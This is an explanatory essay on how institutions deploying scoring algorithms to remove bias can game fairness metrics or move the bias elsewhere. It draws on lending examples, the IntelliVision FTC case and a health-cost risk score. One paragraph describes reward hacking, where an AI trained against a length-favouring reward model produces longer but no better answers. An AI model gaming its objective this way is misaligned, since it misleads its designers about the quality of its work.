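# AI deployed to remove human bias: how the stated purpose is gamed and the bias moved

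## How an institution's purpose becomes a number that a model predicts

Lenders, employers, courts, welfare offices and online platforms use computer programs to score people. The scores determine, or help an official decide, who gets a loan, an interview, bail or a benefit. Banks have scored people with ordinary statistics for decades. Many newer systems use machine learning, in which a program finds patterns in records of past cases and applies them to new ones, so nobody has to write the rules by hand. The stated purpose of such a system is often to remove human bias or error.

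In many documented cases, the bias reappeared at another stage of the decision, against another group, or in a kind of error that nobody was counting, while the figure the institution offered as proof of success improved. How this happens depends a good deal on how the institution turns its purpose, stated in words, into numbers that a model can predict.

### Human bias as the starting point

The promise addressed a real problem. For *Systemic Discrimination Among Large U.S. Employers* (2022), the economists Kline, Rose and Walters sent 83,643 made-up applications to entry-level jobs at 108 of the largest US companies. Most jobs received four pairs of applications, each pair with one distinctively Black name and one distinctively white name. The researchers assigned schools, work histories and other details at random, so that only the names differed systematically across the experiment. Within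 30 days, employers contacted 25.1% of the applicants with white names and 23.0% of those with Black names.

A gap of about two percentage points is small compared with the gaps in earlier experiments of this kind. A review that Kline and colleagues cite found that white applicants typically got 36% more callbacks than Black applicants, compared with about 9% more here. The gap also varied widely between companies. The fifth of companies that discriminated most accounted for nearly half of the contacts that Black applicants lost. Companies where callbacks came from a few central phone numbers had much smaller gaps, so consistent procedures may help. The experiment measures each company's conduct, whether people or software produced it. But the gaps varied little with the outside firm that ran a company's hiring website, and the researchers conclude that screening software probably does not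 explain the differences between employers. They also warn that such a study can miss bias at later stages of hiring.

Findings like these support the case for a machine that treats every file alike. The UK Centre for Data Ethics and Innovation's *Review into bias in algorithmic decision-making* (2020) accepted part of that case. It said that human bias in recruitment is well evidenced, so tools that standardise the process could reduce it. But it found the evidence "far less clear" on whether algorithms carry more or less risk of bias than the human decisions that preceded them. Comparing the two requires knowing what decisions an institution would have made without the system, and few institutions have measured this nearly as carefully as the hiring experiment did.

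### One loan, from purpose to published figure

A hypothetical lender wants to "lend fairly to people who will repay". It has years of records and wants a model to judge new applicants.

The lender must first choose a target variable, the quantity that the model will predict. For "will repay", the lender might choose default, defined as falling 90 days behind on payments within two years. The records have no column for "fairly", so the target leaves it out, and somebody can only check for it afterwards. The target also leaves out whether the loan did the borrower any good, so a borrower who repaid by skipping meals counts as a success.

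The definition also fixes the labels, the categories into which the lender sorts its past borrowers. *Discrimination, artificial intelligence, and algorithmic decision-making* (Zuiderveen Borgesius, 2018), a study for the Council of Europe, draws on the legal scholarship of Solon Barocas and Andrew Selbst to show that the choice of label can put a group at a disadvantage. People roughly agree on which emails are spam, but they agree much less on who is a good employee. If a company defines a good employee as one who is rarely late, and people with an immigrant background tend to live further from work, the label puts them at a disadvantage even where they outperform colleagues at everything else. The lender's 90-day cutoff works in the same way. It gives the label "bad" both to someone with irregular earnings who misses three payments and then clears the whole debt and to someone who never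 paid at all.

Labels exist only for people who got a loan. People the lender refused have no repayment record with it, and neither do people who never applied because they expected a refusal. A model trained on the remaining borrowers may therefore have the least data about the groups that past lenders turned away. A 2019 report from the Brookings Institution, a US think tank, suggests lending to some people who just miss the usual standard and seeing who repays. It also acknowledges that gathering such data costs money and may bring the company no return.

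The model makes its prediction from input features, which are facts about an applicant such as income, existing debts, length of credit history and perhaps a postcode. The lender leaves out race and sex, but it cannot so easily leave out everything that correlates with them. A feature that correlates with both default and race can produce unequal results even if race appears nowhere in the data. Such a feature is a proxy for a protected attribute. Default is also a proxy, but for a goal, since it stands in for the part of the lender's purpose that concerns repayment. Facts that nobody recorded, such as ten years of rent paid on time, have no influence on the prediction. The Centre for Data Ethics and Innovation found that adding new kinds of data could open credit to people with little credit history, but could also bring in more proxies.

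The model calculates a score from the features, here a probability of default. A score of 0.12 means about 12 in 100 comparable borrowers defaulted. The score does not show whether the data included thousands of comparable borrowers or a few dozen, and errors can be high for members of groups with little data.

A score decides nothing until the lender sets a cut-off. Suppose that a repaid loan earns the lender $500 and a default costs it $4,500. If *p* is the probability of default, *g* the gain and *l* the loss, lending pays on average when

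(1 − *p*) × *g* > *p* × *l*, which is the same as *p* < *g* / (*g* + *l*).

With these amounts the cut-off is 500 / 5,000, or 0.10, so the lender refuses the applicant who scored 0.12. Both amounts in the formula are the lender's. The formula leaves out the harm to an applicant who would have repaid and who now goes without a car or borrows at a worse rate elsewhere.

Any cut-off leads to two kinds of mistake. Here a "positive" is a predicted default, so a false positive is someone the model marks as a likely defaulter who would have repaid. A false negative is someone the model passes as safe who then defaults. The table uses invented numbers for 1,000 applicants from each of two groups in a high-risk market, where exactly half of each group would repay.

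| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Applicants | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| Approved, and repay | 280 | 220 |
| Approved, and default (false negatives) | 20 | 20 |
| Refused, but would have repaid (false positives) | 220 | 280 |
| Refused, and would have defaulted | 480 | 480 |
| Approval rate | 30% | 24% |
| Share of good payers refused | 44% | 56% |

The lender sees the 20 defaults in each group, so the model appears to treat the groups alike. The lender cannot see the false positives, because people who are refused a loan have no chance to repay it. All the inequality in the table is in these false positives, since the model turns away 56% of the good payers in group B and 44% of those in group A. To find this out, an analyst would need the kind of trial lending that Brookings describes, or another lender's records on the same people.

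A decision also depends on more than the model. Marketing shapes who applies, a loan officer may overrule the score, and someone sets the interest rate. The Centre for Data Ethics and Innovation therefore argued for judging the whole decision process, because examining the algorithm alone cannot establish whether the outcome is biased.

At the end of the chain, the lender chooses an evidence measure, which is what it reports to a regulator or the public to show how it is doing. It might report approval rates by group, the model's accuracy, or that the model never uses race. The Centre for Data Ethics and Innovation found that financial firms disagree about whether to collect data on protected characteristics, so some lenders have little to report. Even a correct average can hide differences between companies. In the hiring experiment, employers overall contacted men and women at almost exactly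 the same rate, so an industry body that published only the average could have announced that sex made no difference. But Kline and colleagues found that some companies favoured men and others favoured women, and the gap between the sexes varied more from company to company than the racial gap did.

### How US law measures an unequal outcome

Discrimination law shapes much of the choice of figure. Protected attributes are characteristics on which a law forbids discrimination, such as race, sex, religion, age and disability, though the list differs between laws. Disparate treatment means treating a person differently because of such an attribute. An employer does this by calling back an applicant with a distinctively white name and passing over an equivalent applicant with a distinctively Black name, even if the employer feels no hostility. Kline and colleagues note that US employment law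 generally also forbids employers from acting on beliefs about a group's average productivity.

A lender whose model contains no protected attribute is mostly safe from that charge. Its exposure lies in disparate impact, which is disproportionate harm to a protected group from a practice that looks neutral, without proof of intent. The Brookings report sets out the usual test, in which the burden of proof passes back and forth:

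1. The person who complains shows that the practice causes disproportionate harm to a protected group.
2. The company shows that the practice serves a legitimate business purpose.
3. The person who complains shows that another available practice would serve the same purpose with less harm, known as a less discriminatory alternative.

For the invented lender, a refused applicant from group B would point to the approval rates, and the lender would answer that it has to predict default somehow. The third step is to determine whether a different model could predict default about as well while refusing fewer people in group B. The Brookings Institution report calls this step the most essential, because the search for alternatives is what reduces the harm. It is also the hardest step for an outsider, because the data and model needed for the search are often trade secrets.

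For the first step, lawyers and auditors often use the adverse impact ratio, which is one group's selection or approval rate divided by the comparison group's rate. The lender approves 24% of group B and 30% of group A, so its ratio is 24 / 30 = 0.80. Under a rule of thumb in US employment guidelines, federal agencies generally regard a selection rate below four-fifths of the highest group's rate as evidence of adverse impact (Code of Federal Regulations, 2024). The lender's ratio is exactly four-fifths, so it is not below that threshold.

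The ratio is easy to compute because it doesn't require knowing who would have repaid. For the same reason, it ignores the good payers in the table and can raise a false alarm when two groups really do differ in how often they repay. It also depends on whether one counts approvals or refusals. If a lender approves 98% of one group and 90% of another, the ratio of approval rates is 0.92, well above the four-fifths threshold, although the second group's refusal rate is five times as high (10% against 2%). The hiring experiment also gives a ratio of 0.92 (23.0 / 25.1). Because the names were randomised, the experiment shows that race caused that gap, but a four-fifths check on the totals would not have flagged it.

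The legal basis for this has weakened. A 2025 executive order led the Justice Department and the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission (EEOC), which enforces federal law against job discrimination, to drop disparate impact from their civil rights work, according to Bloomberg Government's *DOJ Unintentional Bias Memo Confounds Employers on Hiring Tests* (2026). In June 2026 the Justice Department issued an opinion that the EEOC's guidelines on disparate impact are unconstitutional because they pressed employers to discriminate by race. The opinion doesn't change the statute, and private and state-law claims survive, as the National Law Review's *DOJ Concludes EEOC Disparate-Impact Guidelines Violate the Constitution* (2026) explains. The National Law Review also reports that the EEOC plans to rescind its version of the guidelines that contain the four-fifths rule, with final action projected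 for November 2026, though the agency says other agencies could continue to apply theirs. Law360's *EEOC Poised To Withdraw Disparate Impact Guidance* adds that the proposal has gone to the White House for review. US credit rules also changed in 2026. Outside federal enforcement, bias audits of hiring software still use the ratio on which the four-fifths rule is based.

### When people steer by the figure

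Goodhart's law describes what can happen once an institution is held accountable for such a number. In a 1975 paper on how the Bank of England tried to manage the money supply, the British economist Charles Goodhart wrote that any observed statistical regularity "will tend to collapse once pressure is placed upon ...". Many people know the law in a later paraphrase: when a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure.

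The American psychologist Donald Campbell set out what is now called Campbell's law in a 1976 paper on how to evaluate social programmes. It holds that the more a society uses a quantitative indicator to make decisions, the more pressure people will be under to corrupt it, and the more likely the indicator is to "distort and corrupt the social processes it is intended to monitor". One of his examples was a crackdown on crime in Washington, which led the police to record offences as less serious than they were.

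The invented lender could also improve its adverse impact ratio without changing its model or lending to more people in group B. Suppose its website starts warning people with short credit histories that they are unlikely to succeed, and 100 people in group B whom the model would have refused decide not to apply. The lender still approves 240 people from that group, but out of 900 applicants instead of 1,000. Its approval rate for group B rises from 24% to 26.7%, and its adverse impact ratio rises from 0.80 to 0.89.

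## What it means to game a stated purpose, and to move bias instead of removing it

The lender whose website discouraged 100 people in group B from applying raised its adverse impact ratio and made no extra loans. This is proxy gaming, which means improving a measure that stands in for a goal without advancing the goal. Where the goal is a stated purpose such as removing human bias, proxy gaming has three parts:

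1. An institution gains from appearing to meet the purpose. It might win customers, satisfy a regulator or quieten its critics.
2. Outsiders cannot observe directly whether it meets the purpose, so the appearance rests on an evidence measure.
3. The institution's effort goes into that measure, which improves while the purpose comes no nearer.

To establish gaming, someone has to look beyond the published figure and find out what happened to the goal, compared with the baseline of decisions people would have made without the system. If both the figure and the goal improved, the institution had a useful measure and worked on it.

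The management scholar Steven Kerr described this problem in a 1975 article, *On the Folly of Rewarding A, While Hoping for B*. One of his examples was orphanages, which were meant to place children in good homes. An orphanage's budget, its staff and its director's prestige depended largely on how many children lived there, so a director who placed children quickly was worse off. Kerr blamed such arrangements partly on managers' fascination with "objective" criteria, which leads them to reward whatever they can count. He also allowed for hypocrisy, since the people who set the rewards sometimes get the behaviour they want, whatever they say in public. A regulator that hopes for fair lending but rewards a high ratio creates the same conflict between purpose and reward.

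### Mistakes, reward hacking and fairwashing

An honest mistake in choosing what to measure can do great harm without any gaming. *Measurement and Fairness* (Jacobs and Wallach, 2019) discusses a fault that Human Rights Watch found in Universal Credit, a UK benefit that depends on monthly earnings. The system added up a claimant's wages over a rolling month that began when the person applied. Someone who received £1,000 on 30 March and another £1,000 on 29 April could therefore appear to have earned £2,000 in one month, and would lose benefit as a result. The fault lay in how the system measured income, and it would have done the same damage if nobody had published a figure on the system's performance. A lender that picks a poor target variable in good faith has likewise made a mistake without gaming anything. It starts gaming when it gains from a figure that hides the mistake and works on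 improving that figure instead of correcting the mistake.

In reward hacking, an AI system scores well on its objective in a way its designers did not want. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022) gives a hypothetical example in which good answers tend to be long because they contain more information, and a scoring model learns to favour length. Training a model to maximise those scores then produces longer answers that are no better, and the designers are among the people misled. When an institution games its stated purpose, the model may do exactly what its designers intended, and the people misled are regulators, customers or the public.

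Fairwashing means making an unfair system appear fair through selected data, measures or explanations. *Fairness Hacking* (Meding and Hagendorff, 2023) describes two deliberate ways to do it. An analyst can keep one fairness measure and add or drop groups until the result looks good. Or the analyst can keep the groups, compute many measures and report only one that the system passes. Meding and Hagendorff model both on p-hacking, in which researchers rerun a statistical analysis until a chance result looks significant. They tried both on real data, including a US survey of medical spending with 134 yes-or-no attributes to choose from. Most fairwashing is also proxy gaming, but an institution can game a measure without selecting anything. The lender, for example, gamed a ratio that it calculated correctly and that a regulator could have chosen in advance.

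### How a gap of zero can hide a gap of 27 points

Bias is relocated when unequal error shrinks at the stage, group or error type being measured but appears or grows at another. At another invented lender, loan officers have so far decided every application. Two groups each include 600 creditworthy applicants, or people who would repay. The example assumes that somebody can identify them all, though a real lender could not.

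The officers approve 480 of these people in group A and 360 in group B. The lender then announces that it will remove human bias by replacing the officers with a model. Because the model is unreliable for people with little credit history, the lender adds a screen that rejects any applicant whose credit file is too short. The model evaluates everyone else.

| Creditworthy applicants | Group A | Group B | Gap |
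|---|---|---|---|
| Applied | 600 | 600 | |
| Approved by loan officers | 480 (80%) | 360 (60%) | 20 points |
| Passed the new file-length screen | 540 (90%) | 360 (60%) | 30 points |
| Approved by the model, out of those who passed | 486 (90%) | 324 (90%) | 0 points |
| Approved under the new system, out of all who applied | 486 (81%) | 324 (54%) | 27 points |

The lender reports that its model approves 90% of creditworthy applicants in both groups. The figure is correct, and the gap between the groups has disappeared at the stage where officers used to decide. But over the whole process, the gap has grown from 20 points to 27. Six more creditworthy applicants in group A get loans than before, and 36 fewer in group B.

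The arithmetic shows why the reported figure cannot reveal this. If *s* is the share of a group's creditworthy applicants who pass the screen and *m* is the share of those whom the model approves, the group's true approval rate is *s* × *m*. When *m* is the same for both groups, the true gap is

*m* × (*s*<sub>A</sub> − *s*<sub>B</sub>) = 0.9 × (0.9 − 0.6) = 0.27.

The reported gap compares only the two values of *m*, so it stays at zero whatever the screen does. Suppose a milder screen had passed 480 people in group B instead of 360. The model would have approved 432 of them, or 72% of the group's good payers. The lender would still have reported a gap of zero, but the true gap would have been 9 points. The new system would have been a real improvement on the loan officers, even though some of the bias had moved to the screen.

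Bias can therefore move to another stage even as the whole process becomes fairer. Comparing the rate for the whole process with the baseline shows whether the process improved or the bias only moved. The baseline also shows whether the bias moved at all. If the lender had always rejected short files, the inequality at the screening stage would be an old problem that nobody had measured.

Bias can also move between groups. Suppose a lender has 100 creditworthy applicants in each of four groups, and approves 90 Black men, 50 Black women, 50 white men and 90 white women. It approves 70% of Black and 70% of white applicants, and 70% of men and 70% of women, so neither a report by race nor a report by sex shows a gap. If the lender reached those figures by favouring some subgroups at the expense of others, the unequal treatment has moved to combinations of race and sex, which neither report covers.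 Bias can also move between kinds of error. A lender that loosens its cut-off for one group will refuse fewer good payers in that group, but it will also lend to more people who default and end up with debts and a damaged credit record.

### Why pressure breaks the link between measure and goal

Goodhart's law covers several different mechanisms. Manheim and Garrabrant (2018), in *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law*, separate four of them.

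The regressional effect comes from chance. In Manheim and Garrabrant's simplest model, the measure equals the goal plus random noise, so anyone who selects a high value of the measure also selects for noise. Suppose a lender tries 20 versions of a model on a sample of past applicants and keeps the one with the smallest gap between groups. The gap is small partly because of luck, and it will probably widen in use. If luck and real differences contribute equally to the spread of the results, and both follow a bell curve, about half of the chosen version's lead over the average version is luck. Manheim and Garrabrant hold that this effect occurs with any inexact measure.

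The extremal effect appears when pressure on a measure pushes it outside the range where people observed its link to the goal. One example is a wind gauge that reads too low when the wind is faster than the gauge was designed to measure. In lending, a somewhat narrower gap in approval rates may well mean that a lender has stopped turning away people who would repay. But a lender could also force the gap to exactly zero by approving people in group B at random, while still refusing many in that group who would repay.

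Causal effects arise when someone using a measure to pursue a goal takes an action that breaks the connection between the two. A simple example is a teacher who changes pupils' grades, which does not improve their learning.

Adversarial effects involve a second party with its own goals. Manheim and Garrabrant call one version the cobra effect, after a possibly untrue story that British authorities in colonial India paid a reward for dead cobras until people began to breed them. In their model, someone attaches a reward to a measure, and the person seeking the reward finds and changes a cause of the measure that had previously been constant or unobserved. The file-length screen closely fits this model. When loan officers made the decisions, every applicant reached an officer, so a regulator choosing a measure had no reason to ask what share of applicants did. The lender then used the screen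 to reduce that share.

The right remedy depends on why the gap looked small. Testing the model on a fresh sample of applicants will expose a gap that was small by luck, but not the file-length screen, which removes the same kinds of people from every sample before they reach the model.

### Checking whether the figure measures the purpose

Social scientists have long had tests for this sort of problem, and Jacobs and Wallach brought them to the study of fair algorithms. They distinguish a construct, an abstract idea such as fairness or good teaching, from its operationalisation, the procedure that turns the idea into a number. They argue that many harms attributed to algorithms come from a mismatch between the two.

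One test is reliability, which is whether a procedure gives similar results when nothing relevant has changed. Jacobs and Wallach cite a statistical model that used pupils' test scores to rate a New York teacher with more than 26 years' experience. The teacher scored 6 out of 100 one year and 96 the next. The lender's figure would do much better on this test, since it could be 90% for both groups every quarter.

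A reliable measure can still be invalid, though. Jacobs and Wallach divide validity into seven aspects, and the table applies them to the lender's zero gap as a measure of unbiased lending.

| Aspect of validity | Question | The lender's zero gap |
|---|---|---|
| Face | Does the result look plausible? | Yes |
| Content | Does the measure cover the whole idea? | No, it omits everyone the screen rejected |
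| Convergent | Does it agree with sound measures of the same idea? | No, the rates for all good payers differ by 27 points |
| Discriminant | Does it capture some other idea instead? | Yes, it captures how the model treats people with long files |
| Predictive | Does it predict related facts that went into neither the measure nor the model? | Poorly, since good payers in group B still go without loans more often |
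| Hypothesis | Does it support well-founded expectations about the idea? | Doubtful, since one would expect unbiased lending to narrow the old gap |
| Consequential | What happens when people rely on it? | The lender has no reason to reconsider the screen |

Agreement between measures can mislead when they share a flaw. A second auditor who also starts counting at the model will find the same gap of zero. Jacobs and Wallach make the same point about crime prediction, where scores that all rely on arrest records will tend to agree.

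The lender might answer that it promised only equal treatment by the model. Jacobs and Wallach call fairness an essentially contested construct, meaning that people hold different and sometimes conflicting ideas of it. They think many seemingly mathematical disputes about fairness are disputes about values, and they conclude that anyone who measures fairness should say which idea they are measuring. The lender advertised the removal of human bias from its lending, and most applicants would take that to cover the decision to reject them for a short file. Its answer would be good if it had instead advertised a model that treats long files alike.

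### The argument and three objections

The argument against accepting an improved figure as proof has four premises and a conclusion:

1. An institution that deploys a system to remove bias benefits when others believe that it has done so.
2. Their belief rests on an evidence measure, because they cannot observe bias directly.
3. The measure covers some stages, groups and kinds of error, and leaves out others.
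4. The institution can change what the measure leaves out, and this is sometimes cheaper than treating people more equally.
5. Therefore the measure can improve while the overall bias stays the same or grows, so the improvement does not by itself show that the system removed bias.

The system may have worked even if the conclusion is true. How much doubt the conclusion justifies depends mostly on the fourth premise, because some measures are hard to game. If a regulator counts everyone who starts an application, for instance, a screen like the lender's can't improve the figure. Only evidence from actual deployments can show how often institutions take the easier course.

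The argument counts against treating any proxy as sufficient evidence, but it gives no reason to do without proxies. On one view it proves too much, because every deployment needs proxies, and even a bank that relied on loan officers would need some number to judge their work. Manheim and Garrabrant's regressional effect supports part of this objection, since every inexact measure diverges from its goal to some extent, but the extent varies. *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law* (2025) describes mathematical work in which the law holds in some cases and fails in others, depending on how common extreme values are in the goal and in the discrepancy between goal and measure. The approval rate for all creditworthy applicants is also a proxy, and it would have revealed the problem with the screen.

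Gaming, as used here, does not require intent, although the word implies it in ordinary speech and may seem unfair to people who meant well. The lender's engineers could have added the screen only because the model made bad predictions from short files. The team that picked the best of 20 models could sincerely believe it had found the fairest one. Intent rightly affects how much blame people deserve, which is a good reason to keep fairwashing as a separate term. But the 36 good payers in group B lost their loans whatever the engineers intended, and intent does not affect whether the lender's figure supports its claim. A definition that required intent would also be hard to apply, because outsiders would have to prove what the engineers were thinking before calling the figure misleading. US disparate impact law does not require proof of intent either.

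A stronger objection is that moving bias into software is useful, even if the bias remains. Kleinberg, Ludwig and colleagues (2019), in *Discrimination In The Age Of Algorithms*, argue that algorithms can make discrimination easier to prove. A loan officer accused of bias may lie about why they refused someone, or may not know. An investigator can change one fact about an applicant and see whether an algorithm's decision changes. The investigator can also examine the training data and the outcome the designers told the program to predict. They can then trace a gap between groups to the choice of outcome, the choice of inputs, the training procedure, or differences between the groups that arose before anyone applied.

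The file-length screen illustrates their point. An investigator with access to the system could submit the same applicant twice, with a short file and a long one, and find the rule almost immediately. The lender could then delete the rule, whereas it had no such simple way to remove the loan officers' 20-point gap. If the model then approved 90% of good payers with short files too, the true gap would fall to zero, though the model might do worse on people about whom it has little data.

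But the advantage depends on records and access. Kleinberg and colleagues say that the benefits will come only if the law requires companies to store every component of an algorithm, including its training data, and make them available for examination. Without such safeguards, they warn, discrimination could become even harder to detect. Their method also works best on bias inside the software. They point out that a well-regulated system can record each time a person overrules the algorithm, but no such record exists for people who read a discouraging website and never applied. The objection therefore holds where bias has moved into documented software that an outsider may test, but not where it has moved into marketing, informal advice or an unrecorded screen.

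### "Zero gender or racial bias"

A case brought by the US Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which polices deceptive advertising, shows how hard these definitions can be to apply. IntelliVision Technologies sold facial recognition software that its parent company built into home security systems and touch panels, which let residents gain access by scanning their faces. According to the FTC's complaint, *In the Matter of IntelliVision Technologies Corp*, the company advertised "zero gender or racial bias" on its website from late 2018 to early 2024 and attributed this to training on millions of faces from around the world.

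The FTC alleged that IntelliVision had no tests to support the claim. In 2019, 2022 and 2023, the company had submitted its algorithms to the National Institute of Standards and Technology, a federal agency that tests face recognition. The published results showed that error rates differed by sex and region of birth. The software also ranked outside the top 100 for one common error, failing to recognise that two images show the same person. The millions of faces were images of about 100,000 people and variants the company had generated from those images.

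IntelliVision stood to gain from appearing unbiased. The closest thing it had to a measure of evidence was the number of faces in its training data, and generating variants of images increased that number without adding new people, which resembles proxy gaming. But developers routinely generate variants to train such software, and nothing in the complaint shows that the company did so to improve its advertising. The company had no favourable figure for error rates to game, so that part of the case is better described as an unsupported claim. The case also does not establish that bias moved, because the complaint contains no baseline, such as the errors people make when they check faces, and no earlier measurement to compare against.

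The commissioners approved the complaint unanimously, but Ferguson (2024), in *Concurring Statement of Commissioner Andrew N. Ferguson*, declined to define an unbiased system as one with equal error rates. He noted that other definitions might consider the developers' intentions, or whether a disparity reflects real differences that would be impossible or uneconomical to overcome. He supported the complaint because IntelliVision had used the word "bias" without saying what it meant. In his view, a seller who leaves such a claim ambiguous must be able to support every reasonable interpretation of it, including equal error rates. This gives sellers a practical reason to follow Jacobs and Wallach's advice to state which idea of fairness a figure measures.

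The company settled. After a second unanimous vote, the FTC announced a final order that forbids the company to make claims about the software's accuracy or lack of bias unless competent and reliable testing supports them. The order dates from January 2025 and runs for 20 years, according to *FTC Sends a Reminder to Facial Recognition Tech Companies*, a summary of the case by the law firm Faegre Drinker.

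Federal policy has since changed. Under the government's AI Action Plan of July 2025, the FTC was to review all its existing orders and seek changes to any that unduly burden AI innovation. In December 2025 the FTC set aside its order against Rytr, whose writing tool could generate consumer reviews. The IntelliVision order appears to remain in force. The FTC's case page, *In the Matter of Intellivision Technologies Corp*, lists it as final, and there is no known move to reopen it.

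The FTC also relied on different legal theories, objecting to what customers might do with Rytr's product and to what IntelliVision told its customers. *A Look at the FTC's Current Approach to AI Regulation* (DiResta, 2026) finds that the agency has pulled back from cases like the one against Rytr but still pursues false claims about what AI products can do. Ferguson, who supported the IntelliVision complaint, now chairs the agency.

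In July 2026 the FTC proposed a policy statement under which AI companies could be deceiving consumers if they distort their systems' outputs for undisclosed ideological ends. In *The FTC Statement on AI Bias Lacks Conviction*, Moriarty (2026), a former adviser to the agency, interprets the statement's legal reasoning as applying to what companies claim or imply about their models. On that reading, a developer could also face a charge of deception for quietly adjusting a model to equalise results between groups and selling it as unbiased, if customers reasonably took "unbiased" to mean that nobody had adjusted the results.

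## Choosing what to predict: health and crime risk scores

The invented lender produced an unequal outcome by rejecting people before the model could score them. Bias can also enter when a model scores everyone and predicts its target variable accurately for every group, if that variable measures the goal better for one group than for another. The best-documented case is a tool that US hospitals used in the 2010s to choose patients for extra care.

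### The cost of care and the need for it

Many US health systems run care-management programmes that give patients with complex needs dedicated nurses, extra primary care appointments and help with coordinating their treatment. Because the programmes are expensive, hospitals rely on software to identify the patients who need them most. *Dissecting Racial Bias in an Algorithm Used to Manage the Health of Populations* (Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues, 2019) examined one of the largest of these products. By industry estimates, such tools scored about 200 million people in the United States each year.

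The researchers had the software's inputs, scores and target variable, along with the medical records of the people it scored. They studied 6,079 Black and 43,539 white insured patients at a large academic hospital between 2013 and 2015. The software used a patient's insurance claims from the previous year, including age, sex, diagnoses, medications and costs, but not race. Patients who scored above the 97th percentile qualified for the programme automatically. The hospital referred those above the 55th percentile to their primary care doctors, who considered whether to enrol them.

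The score's stated purpose was to find patients with complex health needs, but it was built to predict the total cost of a patient's care in the coming year. It was well calibrated for cost, meaning that a given score corresponded to roughly the same average cost for Black and white patients. At the median score, care cost an average of $5,147 for Black patients and $4,995 for white patients. In the top 5% of scores, the averages were $35,541 and $34,059.

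The risk score was not calibrated for illness, because Black patients were sicker than white patients with the same score. At the 97th percentile, Black patients had an average of 4.8 active chronic conditions and white patients 3.8. Laboratory tests and blood pressure readings also showed that Black patients had more severe diabetes, high blood pressure, kidney failure and anaemia at the same score, so the gap was not just a product of how doctors recorded diagnoses.

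The explanation is that hospitals and insurers spent an average of $1,801 less per year on Black patients than on white patients with the same number of chronic conditions. They spent less on surgery and specialists but more on emergency visits and dialysis. Obermeyer and colleagues point to obstacles such as transport, work and childcare, and to mistrust and unequal treatment within the health system. The software correctly predicted lower spending on Black patients, and the hospital took this as a sign of better health.

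To estimate how this gap affected admissions, the researchers simulated a programme without it. They replaced white patients above the cut-off with sicker Black patients below it until Black and white patients at the cut-off were equally ill. The share of Black patients among those who automatically qualified rose from 17.7% to 46.5%.

They then trained three models on two-thirds of the data, changing only the target variable, and tested them on the remaining third. The table describes the patients each model placed in the top 3%.

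| Target variable | Black patients' share of the top 3% | Share of all costs | Share of all active chronic conditions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total cost | 14.1% | 16.5% | 10.5% |
| Avoidable cost (emergency visits and hospital stays) | 21.0% | 14.2% | 13.0% |
| Number of active chronic conditions | 26.7% | 12.1% | 14.8% |

Predicting illness instead of total cost nearly doubled the share of Black patients, to 26.7%, still well below the simulation's 46.5%. The simulation used the illnesses that patients turned out to have, whereas a model must predict them, so 26.7% is probably a better guide to what a hospital could achieve with a new label.

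The first and last rows also show why a company might hesitate to switch. The model that predicted illness identified patients who accounted for less of the total cost. Obermeyer and colleagues note that the Society of Actuaries judged the accuracy of ten leading products in 2016 by how well they predicted cost. A company that switched to predicting illness could therefore have looked worse on the measure its industry used. But the evidence fits an honest mistake better than proxy gaming. Predicting cost was defensible, since the programme was partly meant to save money, and nothing in the study suggests that the company knew about the racial gap.

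Doctors corrected little of the bias. Black patients made up 19.2% of those who enrolled, close to the 18.3% that random enrolment at each score level would have produced. The researchers had no data on how doctors chose patients before the software arrived, so the study shows that the score was biased but not whether it was more biased than those earlier choices.

### What happened to the tool

Obermeyer and colleagues took their results to the manufacturer, which repeated the analysis on about 3.7 million insured patients. At equal scores, Black patients in that dataset had 48,772 more active chronic conditions than white patients. The researchers and the manufacturer then tried a new target variable that combined predictions of health and cost. This cut the excess by 84%, to 7,758 conditions. The researchers hoped a future version would include the improvement.

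The paper did not name the product. In October 2019, New York's health and financial regulators identified it as Impact Pro, sold by Optum, a subsidiary of UnitedHealth Group. In a letter, they told the company to show that the algorithm was not discriminatory or stop using it, according to FOX 5 NY's *NY investigating UnitedHealth over use of allegedly racially biased algorithm*. They wrote that discriminatory results are unlawful in New York "whether intentional or not".

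*Against Predictive Optimization* (Wang, Kapoor and colleagues, 2023) reports that Impact Pro was still in use in early 2023 and lists health care costs as its target variable. NCQA's *Dissecting Algorithmic Bias*, an account of a later talk by Obermeyer, says the algorithm became 84% less biased after retraining. The 2019 experiment reported the same figure, and the NCQA account does not establish that hospitals ever received a version with the new target.

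The research also led to general advice for hospitals and developers. The *Algorithmic Bias Playbook* (2021), from the University of Chicago's Booth School of Business, tells them to first define what information an ideal algorithm would provide. They can then measure bias against that ideal instead of against whatever the software predicts.

### Why better prediction does not help

The same problem can be written in a general form. Let *T* be the true outcome, such as a patient's need for care, and let *L* be the label, such as the cost that appears in the records. The label equals the true outcome plus an error:

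*L* = *T* + *e*.

Suppose a model is perfectly calibrated for the label, so that people with a score of *s* have an average label of *s* in both group A and group B. Their average true outcome is then *s* minus the average error in their group. At any given score, the difference between the groups is

*T*<sub>B</sub> − *T*<sub>A</sub> = *e*<sub>A</sub> − *e*<sub>B</sub>,

where each letter now stands for a group's average at that score.

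Suppose we measure need as the amount a patient's care would cost if nothing prevented them from getting it. Patients in group A receive all the care they need, while each patient in group B receives $1,800 less than they need. The average error is then zero for group A and −$1,800 for group B. Among patients with a score of $10,000, those in group A need $10,000 of care and those in group B need $11,800. More data or a more powerful model would predict *L* more precisely but would not change this difference.

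If the average error is the same for both groups at every score, the difference disappears. Random billing mistakes, for example, would make individual labels less reliable without favouring either group. *Risk Scores, Label Bias, and Everything but the Kitchen Sink* (Zanger-Tishler, Nyarko and Goel, 2023) proves that when the error is independent of the features, giving the model more information generally improves its predictions of both the label and the true outcome. When the error is systematic, extra information can make predictions of the true outcome worse, as can happen in criminal justice.

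### Rearrest as a measure of crime

US courts use risk scores to help decide whom to release before trial. Judges want to know whether a person will commit a crime, but nobody has a complete record of crimes. Developers therefore train their models on later arrests or convictions. COMPAS, a widely used commercial tool, predicts rearrest within two years or failure to appear in court.

Suppose that 40% of the people released in each of two groups commit another crime. Police arrest half of these offenders in group A and three-quarters in group B, because they patrol group B's neighbourhoods more heavily. The rearrest rates are then 20% and 30%, so the average error in the formula is −20 percentage points for group A and −10 for group B. A model that predicted rearrest perfectly would rate group B as one and a half times as dangerous as group A, although the two groups reoffend equally often.

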